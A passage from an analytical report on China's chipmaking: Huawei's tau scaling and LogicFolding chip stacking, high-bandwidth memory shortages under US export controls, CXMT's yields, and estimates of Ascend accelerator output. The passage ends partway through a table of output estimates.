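Competition is also weaker, since ASML shipped its first scanner designed for advanced packaging only in 2025. A Chinese packaging firm can therefore buy an SMEE machine without giving up much, while a chip factory would lose yield and speed. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese semiconductor executive as saying in 2023, about domestic machines for making the chips themselves, that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE gets money and practice from packaging sales, but learns little about the lenses or nanometre alignment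 that an immersion scanner needs.

### The tau scaling law

In May 2026 Huawei presented a theory of how chips could keep improving without smaller transistors. He Tingbo proposed to judge progress by time, written τ (the Greek letter tau), instead of by size. τ can be the time a transistor takes to switch, a signal takes to cross a circuit, or a message takes to travel between computers. Her rule is that each year's τ should be last year's divided by a factor α:

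τ(next year) = τ(this year) / α

She puts α at about 1.3 for phones and up to 10 for AI systems. Since α differs between products and depends on what engineers achieve, the rule is more like a company target than a law. Huawei plans to raise the clock speed of its fastest phone core from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, an increase of only 9 percent a year. The rest of the 30 percent would have to come from memory, design and software.

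STEEL Team and colleagues point out that engineers outside Huawei already have a name for designing transistors, packages and systems together, "system-technology co-optimization". Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, found "little new here". He is right about the general principle, but LogicFolding, Huawei's method for stacking circuits, is new.

### How LogicFolding shortens wires

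A processor works in steps set by a clock. Between two ticks, a signal has to leave one storage circuit, pass through several logic gates and reach the next storage circuit. The slowest of these paths limits the clock speed of the whole core, and on a modern chip much of the delay comes from wires. A longer wire has more resistance and more capacitance (it takes more charge to change its voltage), so the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers break up long wires with amplifying circuits called buffers, which use power and space.

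LogicFolding splits a block of circuits between two dies and bonds them face to face. If a square block is 1 mm wide, each of two square layers with half its area is 0.71 mm wide, so typical distances shrink by 29 percent. He Tingbo reports that wires in a representative core became about 30 percent shorter, very close to this estimate, and that the core needed less than half as many clock buffers. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) gives later figures of 20 percent for typical wires and up to 70 percent for some of the slowest paths.

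The bonds must be very close together for this to work. If they are much further apart than the wires they connect, signals have to detour sideways to reach one, which uses up the saving. He Tingbo recommends a bond pitch less than three times the pitch of the top metal layer, and ideally the two would be equal. That layer's pitch is about 720 nm, so the 1.5 µm bond pitch in Huawei's first product is about 2.1 times as large.

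The two wafers must also line up to within 0.5 µm. That tolerance is tight for packaging but about 200 times looser than the overlay of ASML's best immersion scanners, which helps explain why Huawei chose this route.

### What the Kirin 9050 Pro contains

The first LogicFolding product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei's papers call Kirin 2026. Its two dies are the same size, as wafer-to-wafer bonding requires, and this supports Yang's account. TrendForce reports about 50 million bonds, which is also consistent with the die size, since a 121 mm² die has room for 54 million at a pitch of 1.5 µm. Only 10 to 15 percent of the bonds carry signals.

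The teardown shows a more modest design than He Tingbo's definition suggests. Bùi reported that in the fastest core, most of the circuits that calculate are on the upper die and the caches are directly below them, and that the graphics and AI units are split similarly. AMD has sold processors with a separate layer of cache since 2022. Huawei's chip has far denser connections than AMD's and splits every major block, but the split seems to run mainly between logic and memory. There is less evidence that it divides the gates of a single calculation between two layers, which is the bolder part of the idea. He Tingbo calls this first version "deliberately conservative" and writes that Huawei folded only selected critical paths.

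Stacking leaves less room for circuits on the lower die. About 80,000 TSVs carry power and signals through that die, and the space kept clear of circuits around them takes up about 8 percent of its area, according to Bùi. That is about 120 square micrometres per TSV.

### Density per footprint and density per layer

Huawei plans to exceed 400 million transistors per mm² by 2031, which it presents as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. This figure is density per footprint, which counts the transistors in all the layers and divides by the area of one. Foundries normally quote the density of a single layer. Making such chips in quantity would therefore not defy the industry's consensus that anything at 5 nm or below needs EUV, contrary to Fortune (2026).

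Huawei also counts transistors generously. Its formula for one layer is:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

For N+3, this gives 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or 154 million transistors per mm², close to the 155 million that Huawei reports for the Kirin 9030 Pro. The formula assumes two transistors for every gate pitch, with no gaps, but real cells need space to isolate them from their neighbours. The cells in the Bohr metric average 1.47 transistors per gate pitch, so that metric gives N+3 only 113 million per mm².

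Multiplying Huawei's figures by 1.47 / 2, or 0.737, makes them comparable with the ones analysts use. Huawei's 400 million for 2031 becomes 295 million, the same as STEEL Team and colleagues' figure for that year. Their figure for 2030 is 215 million. Dividing each target by the number of layers shows what SMIC would have to achieve to meet it.

| Chip or target | Per mm² of footprint | Layers | Average per layer |
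|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro (N+3) | 113 million | 1 | 113 million |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 175 million | 2 | 88 million |
| Huawei's target for 2030 | 215 million | 2 | 108 million |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | 295 million | 2 or 3 | 148 or 98 million |
| AMD MI450X, 2026 | 460 million | 2 | 230 million |

SMIC could reach the 2030 target without a better process, since two full layers of N+3 would give a density of 227 million. STEEL Team and colleagues think the increase to 295 million in 2031 would require a third layer, a denser process or some use of EUV. AMD's MI450X, an AI accelerator with a 2 nm die stacked on a 3 nm one, already has a theoretical density more than 50 percent above Huawei's 2031 target.

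Density per footprint is still useful for some purposes, since it reflects how close circuits are to one another, and a small footprint saves room in a phone. But it doesn't measure cost or output, because each layer still requires a die from SMIC.

### Heat

Two layers of circuits produce heat in the space of one, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other or through the package beneath it. In September 2026, He Tingbo responded to this concern with power measurements from the new Kirin chip. At equal performance, its AI unit used 66 percent less power than the previous chip's, its graphics processor 58 percent less and its fast processor core 41 percent less, according to TrendForce.

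Shorter wires explain only part of the AI unit's saving. It delivers the same 29 trillion operations a second at a clock speed 63 percent lower, so it must do about 2.7 times as much work per tick. That takes more circuits, which the second layer makes room for. At the slower clock, Huawei could lower the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. The energy of each operation depends roughly on the square of the voltage, so this alone would save 58 percent:

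1 − (0.55 / 0.85)² ≈ 0.58

Shorter wires and other changes account for the remaining increase from 58 to 66 percent. Huawei could have achieved some of the same saving on a flat chip by using more silicon and a slower clock.

The processor core is a better test of stacking. According to TechSoda, its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts at the same performance, which would cut power by 33 percent. Here, shorter wires probably made the lower voltage possible, because signals that travel a shorter distance can take longer to switch. TechSoda also puts the area at 62.5 percent of the previous generation's. If that is the core's footprint, each square millimetre still gives off 94 percent as much heat as before (0.59 / 0.625). Running the core at its full 3.1 GHz would raise that figure.

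An AI accelerator is harder to cool than a phone processor, which uses a few watts and is often idle, because it runs in a data centre at hundreds of watts for hours at a time. Keeping cache in the lower layer of the stack limits the problem, because cache gives off less heat than logic. Stacking one busy layer of logic on another would remove that advantage.

### Bonding yield and design software

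He Tingbo puts the yield of Huawei's bonding process at about 100 percent, thanks to spare connections. Her figures for through-silicon vias (TSVs) are consistent with that. If 100 in every million TSVs fail, a chip with 80,000 has eight failures on average. If repairs work 99.9 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent of chips keep a fault.

Even with perfect joints, a stacked chip fails if either die is bad. When a factory bonds whole wafers, it cannot pick out the good dies first, so some good dies end up attached to bad ones. At 0.26 defects per cm², 73 percent of 121 mm² dies work, and both dies work in only 53 percent of stacks. Two wafers would yield about 280 working chips, or 140 per wafer, compared with about 310 per wafer for the single-die Kirin 9030. Spare rows of cache can raise the yield of the lower die, so the real loss is probably smaller. IT之家 relayed a similar judgement,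 that the single dies should yield better than the 9030 Pro's but the finished packages may still yield poorly.

Only the most expensive of Huawei's three main Mate 90 phones, the Pro Max at 9,499 yuan, has the stacked chip, according to Chu (2026) in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. Low yield is one possible reason, but phone makers often reserve their best chip for the top model anyway.

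The same calculation gives a much lower yield for AI chips. At 0.26 defects per cm², 35 percent of 400 mm² dies work, so if two wafers of them were bonded together, only 12 percent of the stacks would work. Huawei would need much cleaner wafers, smaller dies, many spare circuits or a way of bonding tested dies one by one.

Design software is another obstacle. Ordinary tools arrange a chip on a flat surface, but full LogicFolding needs software that can place each cell on either layer and check the timing of paths that cross between them. The layers come from different wafers, so transistors may be faster on one than on the other. A signal can then arrive too early or too late even if each die works well alone. US sanctions keep Huawei from buying the leading American design tools. STEEL Team and colleagues report that Huawei has developed preliminary tools and that Peking University has announced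 a prototype for LogicFolding. He Tingbo calls better tools the most important investment of the next decade.

### What exists and what Huawei plans

| Product or goal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kirin 9050 Pro: two layers, bonds 1.5 µm apart | on sale |
| Kirin 2027: bonds 1 µm apart, 3.39 GHz | test chips |
| Kirin 2028 and 2029: 3.71 and 4 GHz | in design |
| Bonds 720 nm apart | planned within three years |
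| 215 million transistors per mm² of footprint | target for 2030 |
| 295 million transistors per mm² of footprint | target for 2031 |
| Ascend 990: first AI accelerator with LogicFolding | planned for about 2030 |

The step from 1.5 to 1 µm looks achievable, because test chips already have more than 100 million bonds. The density targets are less certain. In one passage, He Tingbo's paper gives 2031 as the date for 400 million transistors per mm², and in another it gives a period ending in 2035. According to TrendForce, bent wafers, alignment and design software will need three to five more years of work.

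TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* confirms that the paper's July 2026 revision still dates the Ascend 990 to about 2030. Until then, Huawei's accelerators will depend on dies placed side by side and on more conventional stacking. Both methods can make good use of SMIC's imperfect wafers, provided Huawei can also get enough fast memory to put beside the processors.

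## High-bandwidth memory

Huawei's newest accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM that China barely makes. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and since December 2024 US rules have kept them from selling any but the slowest types to China. By late 2026, the shortage of HBM seemed to hold back Huawei's best accelerators more than any shortage of processor dies.

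### Why fast memory matters

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The processor uses the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, to compute each token. The parameters don't fit in the processor's small caches, so it has to read them from memory again for every token.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 GB in total. The Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory that delivers 4 TB per second, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), a Japanese news report. For a single user, the fastest possible speed is:

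4,000 GB per second / 70 GB per token ≈ 57 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the parameters. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion in total. A processor that does 1,000 trillion operations a second finishes them in 0.14 milliseconds, while the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds. The processor is idle more than 99 percent of the time, and a processor ten times as fast would still produce only 57 tokens a second.

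Operators waste less of the processor's capacity by serving many users together, because the processor can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But each conversation also has its own working data, which the processor must read again for every token. If that data takes up 1 GB per conversation, the 950DT has room for 74 conversations beside the model. Generating one token for each conversation then requires reading all 144 GB, which takes 36 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 10. Total output rises to about 2,000 tokens a second. Larger memory would make room for more users and faster memory would shorten each round, but a faster processor would hardly help.

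When processing a prompt, by contrast, the processor can work on all the tokens at once. A 1,000-token prompt needs 140 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the parameters have to be read from memory only once, which takes 17.5 milliseconds. Huawei can therefore use its cheaper memory in the 950PR, which processes prompts, and reserve its faster memory for the 950DT, which generates answers and trains models.

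### How HBM is made

HBM is fast mainly because it is wide. HBM3E, the generation that brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 data wires, and each carries up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

1,024 × 9.6 / 8 ≈ 1,229 GB per second

The next generation, HBM4, has 2,048 wires. iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates* reports a bandwidth of more than 2.8 TB per second per stack for HBM4, compared with 128 GB per second for the first HBM.

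A memory factory starts with DRAM wafers much like those for ordinary memory, but it leaves space on each die for through-silicon vias (TSVs). It etches deep holes there, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. It glues the wafer face down to a carrier and grinds away the back until the silicon is tens of micrometres thick and the ends of the copper are exposed. After adding microbumps, it tests the dies, saws the wafer and stacks 8 or 12 good dies on a base die, which contains the circuits that exchange signals with the processor.

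Dies this thin bend easily, and every bump has to join properly. SK Hynix melts the solder in a whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens. The standards body JEDEC has raised its limit on stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Sixteen memory dies and a base die now have about 46 micrometres each, including the joints. That is enough for microbumps, so memory makers can put off switching to hybrid bonding.

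In the last step, a packaging plant mounts the finished stacks within millimetres of the processor, on an interposer or over bridges.

Little of this depends on EUV lithography. Samsung and SK Hynix use EUV for some layers of their newest DRAM, but Micron made the dies for its HBM3E without it. The EUV ban is therefore not the main reason CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, has difficulty with HBM3E.

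### How losses multiply

One bad layer usually ruins a stack, so the chance of a working stack is the chance that one layer succeeds, multiplied by itself once for each layer:

stack yield = (success rate per layer)ⁿ

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

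At a success rate of 95 percent per layer, almost half of all 12-layer stacks fail. Each failed stack wastes a dozen dies, most of them good. Memory makers therefore stack only tested dies and include spare TSVs.

### The export rules and the stockpile

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on HBM in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies the controls by HBM's importance to advanced AI models and supercomputers. The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers four more weeks.

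The rule controls stacks with a memory bandwidth density, or bandwidth divided by area, above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that this sets the threshold at HBM2, a much older generation, and that the rule also covers stacks made outside the United States. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries can use an exception for memory below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre, under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. For a 110 mm² stack, the rule applies above 220 GB per second and the exception is available only below 363 GB per second. A full-speed HBM3E stack of that size has more than three times the bandwidth the exception allows.

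The same rule made it harder for Chinese companies to produce such memory themselves by changing the definition of advanced DRAM used in the restrictions on factories. According to Holland & Knight (2024), one criterion is a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or about 44 nm on a side.

Later rules have left the ban on HBM sales in place. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule of 19 November 2026 that restricts chips for data centres serving Chinese companies remotely. This restriction doesn't extend to HBM, but the rule also gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a customer's processor falls outside the controls.

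Huawei bought heavily before the ban. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips with eight stacks each. At 750,000 chips a year, the stockpile would last a little over two years, until early 2027 if Huawei started using it at the start of 2025. In November 2026, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* described China's existing foreign supplies as diminishing, which fits that timeline.

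Even a large stockpile of older memory would be of limited use for the newest chips. The 910C reads its memory at about 3.2 TB per second, or 400 GB per second for each stack, which is a third of the speed of HBM3E. An accelerator designed for 9.6 TB per second would need 24 of these stacks.

### CXMT's progress

CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024. At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware called this risk production, which means making a product before it has passed all its tests. Two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were trying the memory with their processors and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

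Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gave the first yield figures in October. Two people familiar with the matter said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT still planned to start limited production within two months because Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to increase their output. Its HBM3E would probably cost more than foreign equivalents. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported that production had begun by 7 December but named no source.

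HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, adds that CXMT stacks eight dies with about 3,000 TSVs in each. It also seems to give yields of 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for stacking them, though the wording is muddled. Together these make an overall yield of 21 percent, which matches the lower end of Reuters' range. If the split is right, CXMT loses far more in making the DRAM dies than in stacking them. Such a low die yield is odd for a company with 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue, though HBM dies have to run faster than ordinary ones and have thousands of holes through them.

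A stacking yield of 70 percent over eight layers implies that each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At the same rate, a 12-layer stack would succeed 59 percent of the time, and the overall yield would fall from 21 to about 18 percent.

CXMT is one generation behind the three leaders by product name and about two by speed. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3 in 2022 and of HBM3E in March 2024, so the gap is nearly three years by product name and about four by speed.

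| Company | Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Newest HBM |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | HBM4, due to become its main HBM product in the fourth quarter |
| Samsung | 33% | HBM4 on sale, HBM4E samples with customers |
| Micron | 18% | HBM4 in mass production |
| CXMT | negligible | HBM3E in limited production, with speed closer to HBM3 |

The forecast for SK Hynix comes from the company itself, as reported in ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). CXMT may therefore reach volume production of HBM3E just as its rivals' best customers move to HBM4.

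### Huawei's own memory

Huawei calls the memory in its Ascend 950 chips its own, with HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, but has not said where or how either is made, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was already shipping chips with it.

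"Own" may mean only that Huawei designed the memory. It could have designed the base die and the stack and used DRAM dies from another company, perhaps from older foreign stock. The 950PR went into mass production months before CXMT made its first HBM3E, so HiBL 1.0 must use other memory, possibly an older CXMT product.

The published figures for HiZQ 2.0, 144 GB and 4 TB per second, fit at least two designs. One is four 12-layer stacks of 36 GB, each delivering 1 TB per second, which is within the range of HBM3E. The other is six 8-layer stacks of 24 GB, each delivering only about 670 GB per second, which is slower than standard HBM3 and would be much easier for a Chinese factory to make. A teardown of the 950DT would show which design it uses, but none has appeared.

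Huawei is also working on a custom HBM with 4,096 data wires and 64 channels, twice as many of each as in standard HBM4. Its engineers are due to present a paper on the design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip conference. Each wire would need to carry only about 5.5 billion bits a second, instead of 11 billion, to match HBM4's 2.8 TB per second. Slower wires are easier to make reliable, so Huawei could use the extra width to make up for weaker DRAM.

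The title also mentions built-in memory controllers and five layers joined by hybrid bonding as whole wafers. Bonding whole wafers means the factory cannot select good dies first. If four of the five layers are memory and 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, all four memory dies work in 66 percent of stacks. At CXMT's reported yield of 30 percent, fewer than 1 percent of stacks would work. The design therefore needs much better DRAM wafers than CXMT seems to have for HBM3E, or many spare circuits. Four memory layers would also hold less than the usual 8 or 12, unless Huawei fits more memory on each die.

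The headline of Peddie (2026), *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, goes too far, because Huawei still needs someone to make the DRAM. TechNode noted that the Bloomberg report it summarised did not establish how close the design was to commercial production.

### Bring your own memory

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). But it has asked some customers to find the memory themselves, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026). The Information also reported that the chip would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Peddie dates Huawei's request to early December, but Stan's article appeared on 4 November, so Huawei must have started asking by then.

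The specifications support the report. Eight 12-layer HBM3E stacks, at 1.2 TB per second each, would provide exactly 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB per second of bandwidth. CXMT's 8-layer stacks hold 24 GB each if their dies have the standard capacity, so Huawei would need 12 of them to reach 288 GB.

Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, so customers would have to buy through unofficial channels. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E unit costs about $4,000 there, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, eight would cost $32,000, compared with about $37,000 for the whole 950DT card. The $4,000 price comes from one anonymous broker, and nobody has published reliable figures for how much memory enters China unofficially.

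Reuters' figures for finished accelerators also show how expensive memory has become:

| Accelerator | Earlier price in 2026 | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | more than 110,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | more than 80,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950DT | one sixth to one third less in July | more than 250,000 yuan |

The 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR, although both use the same compute silicon. Memory is the main physical difference between them, but it may not account for the whole price gap, because Huawei can charge more for a more capable chip. The new price is also nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

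### Memory or logic

Memory now looks like a tighter limit than logic on Huawei's accelerator production. At a yield of 35 percent, a logic wafer from SMIC provides about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950 chips. Each 950DT has 144 GB of memory, which takes 48 good DRAM dies at the standard 3 GB each. If each die covers 110 mm², about 580 fit on a wafer. At CXMT's yield of 21 percent, that wafer provides enough memory for two or three accelerators. Huawei would therefore need about ten memory wafers for every logic wafer, compared with three at SK Hynix's yield.

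CXMT makes enough DRAM to supply those wafers in principle, but it would have to give up sales of ordinary memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how demand for HBM has caused memory shortages across many industries, which makes giving up those sales a considerable sacrifice in 2026. CXMT also needs enough equipment to make TSVs and stack dies, steps that ordinary DRAM doesn't require.

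The worldwide shortage, which SK Hynix expects to last until 2030, would make HBM scarce and expensive in China even without export controls. That makes it harder to judge how much the controls contribute. But Reuters' sources said that Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere do, and this difference is better evidence of the controls' effect than the rise in price.

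Memory is not a tighter limit than wafers for every chip designer. Smaller designers such as MetaX and Biren have trouble getting SMIC's 7 nm wafers as well as HBM, so more memory alone would not let them build many more chips. Huawei can sell more of the 950PR, whose cheaper memory is good enough for reading prompts, while it waits for faster memory for the 950DT and 960DT.

The memory limit could also ease sooner than the limits on logic. If CXMT raised its yield from 21 to 42 percent, it would get twice as many stacks from the same wafers without buying more scanners. Its engineers can learn from each batch, and Chinese chipmakers need the memory badly enough to buy imperfect early batches. But much of that learning depends on imported tools, which CXMT could lose access to under the MATCH Act.

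## How much AI computing power China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which accounts for about four fifths of China's output of AI computing power, will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Together, these accelerators will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. SMIC could supply processor dies for several times as many accelerators, so memory supply limits production. About 40 percent of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 output depends on memory from abroad.

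### The output formula

The number of accelerators that the processor dies allow depends on five inputs:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × assembly yield / dies per package

The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm². SemiAnalysis expects Ascend dies to need at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month in its baseline forecast. Each wafer holds about 143 dies of this size, and about 35 percent of them work at SMIC's probable defect density. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages survive assembly. That gives:

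20,000 × 143 × 0.35 × 0.80 / 2 ≈ 400,000 a month, or 4.8 million a year

Memory imposes a separate cap:

accelerators ≤ GB of working memory × assembly yield / GB per accelerator

SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to end up in a finished accelerator, so only those started before August count towards 2026, or roughly 100,000. At CXMT's reported yield of 21 percent, each provides about 365 GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this memory and puts 96 GB in each 950DT, the version that needs HBM:

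100,000 × 365 × 0.75 × 0.80 / 96 ≈ 230,000 a year

Epoch AI's own model gives 240,000, including memory from XMC, a smaller Chinese maker. Both numbers are probably too high for 2026, because CXMT was only starting limited production of HBM3E at the end of the year.

The table changes one input of the first formula at a time. The low wafer figure is a reported plan for 2025, and the high one is all of SMIC's forecast 7 nm-class capacity for 2026. The yields correspond to 0.5 and 0.1 defects per cm², and the range for assembly is only illustrative.

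| Input | Low | Base | High | Accelerators a year, ignoring memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 7,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 1.7–14.4 million |
| Die yield | 14% | 35% | 67% | 1.9–9.2 million |
| Assembly yield | 60% | 80% | 95% | 3.6–5.7 million |

This result depends most on the number of wafers, but more wafers would not give Huawei more 950DTs today, because memory is the limit. Even the lowest result in the table is above the 1.07 million Ascend 950s, counting both versions, that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Those chips need only about 4,500 wafers a month. If CXMT doubled its yield, Huawei could make twice as many 950DTs with Chinese memory. Better assembly would also waste less memory.

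The 950PR avoids the HBM cap. Epoch AI thinks the chip's memory is close to LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Huawei could use spare wafers to make more 950PRs, but the chips' slow memory limits what customers can do with them.

### One Ascend against one Nvidia chip

Analysts usually convert chips to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but warns that peak speed leaves out memory, networking and software.

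| Chip | Operations a second (8-bit) | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | no native 8-bit floating-point mode; about 750 trillion at 16 bits (H100: 989 trillion) | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 0.51 | 1.4 TB/s | 600 W |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 0.51 | 4 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 trillion | 1 | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
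| Nvidia B300 (2025) | about 5,000 trillion | 2.5 | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |

The 950PR's power and bandwidth figures are those TrendForce reported for the Atlas 350, the card in which Huawei sells the chip. The card has 112 GB of memory, while Huawei had promised 128 GB and a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second in its roadmap. Per watt, the 950PR does about 60 percent as many 8-bit operations as the H100 and about half as many as the B300.

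By this measure, which is based on 8-bit arithmetic, each Ascend 950 has a third less computing power than the older 910C, which has larger dies. The measure leaves out the 950's 4-bit mode, which runs twice as fast and suits many trained models. But Nvidia's B300 gains even more from 4-bit arithmetic. It does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, nearly seven times as many as the 950.

The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth, where the B300 has only twice as much as the 950DT. Bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate text, so the 950DT is more competitive at generating text than its arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the two chips offered equal bandwidth per dollar if the 950DT cost $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At the 950DT's September price of about $37,000, the B300 offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

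Real performance also depends on software. Huawei's CANN, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA, is younger and harder to use, so programs typically get less out of an Ascend chip. The 910C's specifications suggest 76 percent of an H100's performance, but DeepSeek rated it at 60 percent, and the gap is a rough indication of how much performance is lost to software.

### The roadmap and what has shipped

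Huawei published a roadmap in September 2025, which Converge Digest summarized, and brought some dates forward a year later.

| Chip | Original date | Status or new date | 8-bit operations a second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | on sale | 1,000 trillion | 1.6 TB/s planned |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | in use | 1,000 trillion | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2,000 trillion | 9.6 TB/s |
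| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2,000 trillion | – |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 trillion | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | about twice the 970 | – |

The figures for the 970 come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei gave the new dates in a keynote in September 2026, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Huawei also said that customers had installed more than 1,000 linked systems of 910C chips and that 950 systems were in large-scale commercial use. 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026) attributes the 1,000 systems to the 950 instead, but the keynote text is the better source, and it would be surprising if customers had installed so many 950 systems that early.

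Most of the fourfold gain Huawei plans from the 950 to the 970 has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, because the 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950 and Epoch AI expects the N+4 process to make the 970 only about 20 percent denser. If Huawei doubles a chip's speed by doubling its silicon, it gets half as many chips from each wafer, and total computing power stays the same. The roadmap is therefore a better guide to the power of each accelerator than to China's total computing power.

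Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, when its Rubin chip is widely available. That figure compares the 4-bit speeds of Rubin and Huawei's 950. If the 960DT arrives on time, Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as that chip. The ratio could be lower still. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives a speed of 120 exaflops (120 million trillion operations a second) for a system of 15,488 chips. If those are 4-bit operations, each chip would be twice as fast as in the original roadmap. The 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200's release in late 2024.

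Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, Shilov reported. It still sells some of the chips' computing power abroad. Huawei Cloud planned to open a service running on the Ascend 950 to Chinese customers on 30 September and to foreign customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

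### Estimates of total output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used the same number for 2025 in a deliberately aggressive scenario, with 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

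The table converts these and other estimates to H100-equivalents. For 2025 it counts every chip as a 910C, which makes the result an upper limit. For later years it counts every chip as a 950, except in Epoch AI's totals, which use Epoch's own product mix. The two wafer-based rows apply the output formula to forecasts from SemiAnalysis and the bank Morgan Stanley. Morgan Stanley's limit of 18,000 wafers a month covers all AI chips that SMIC makes, but SemiAnalysis' 20,000 covers only Ascend chips.

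| Year | Estimate | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | up to 0.2 million | up to 0.15 million |
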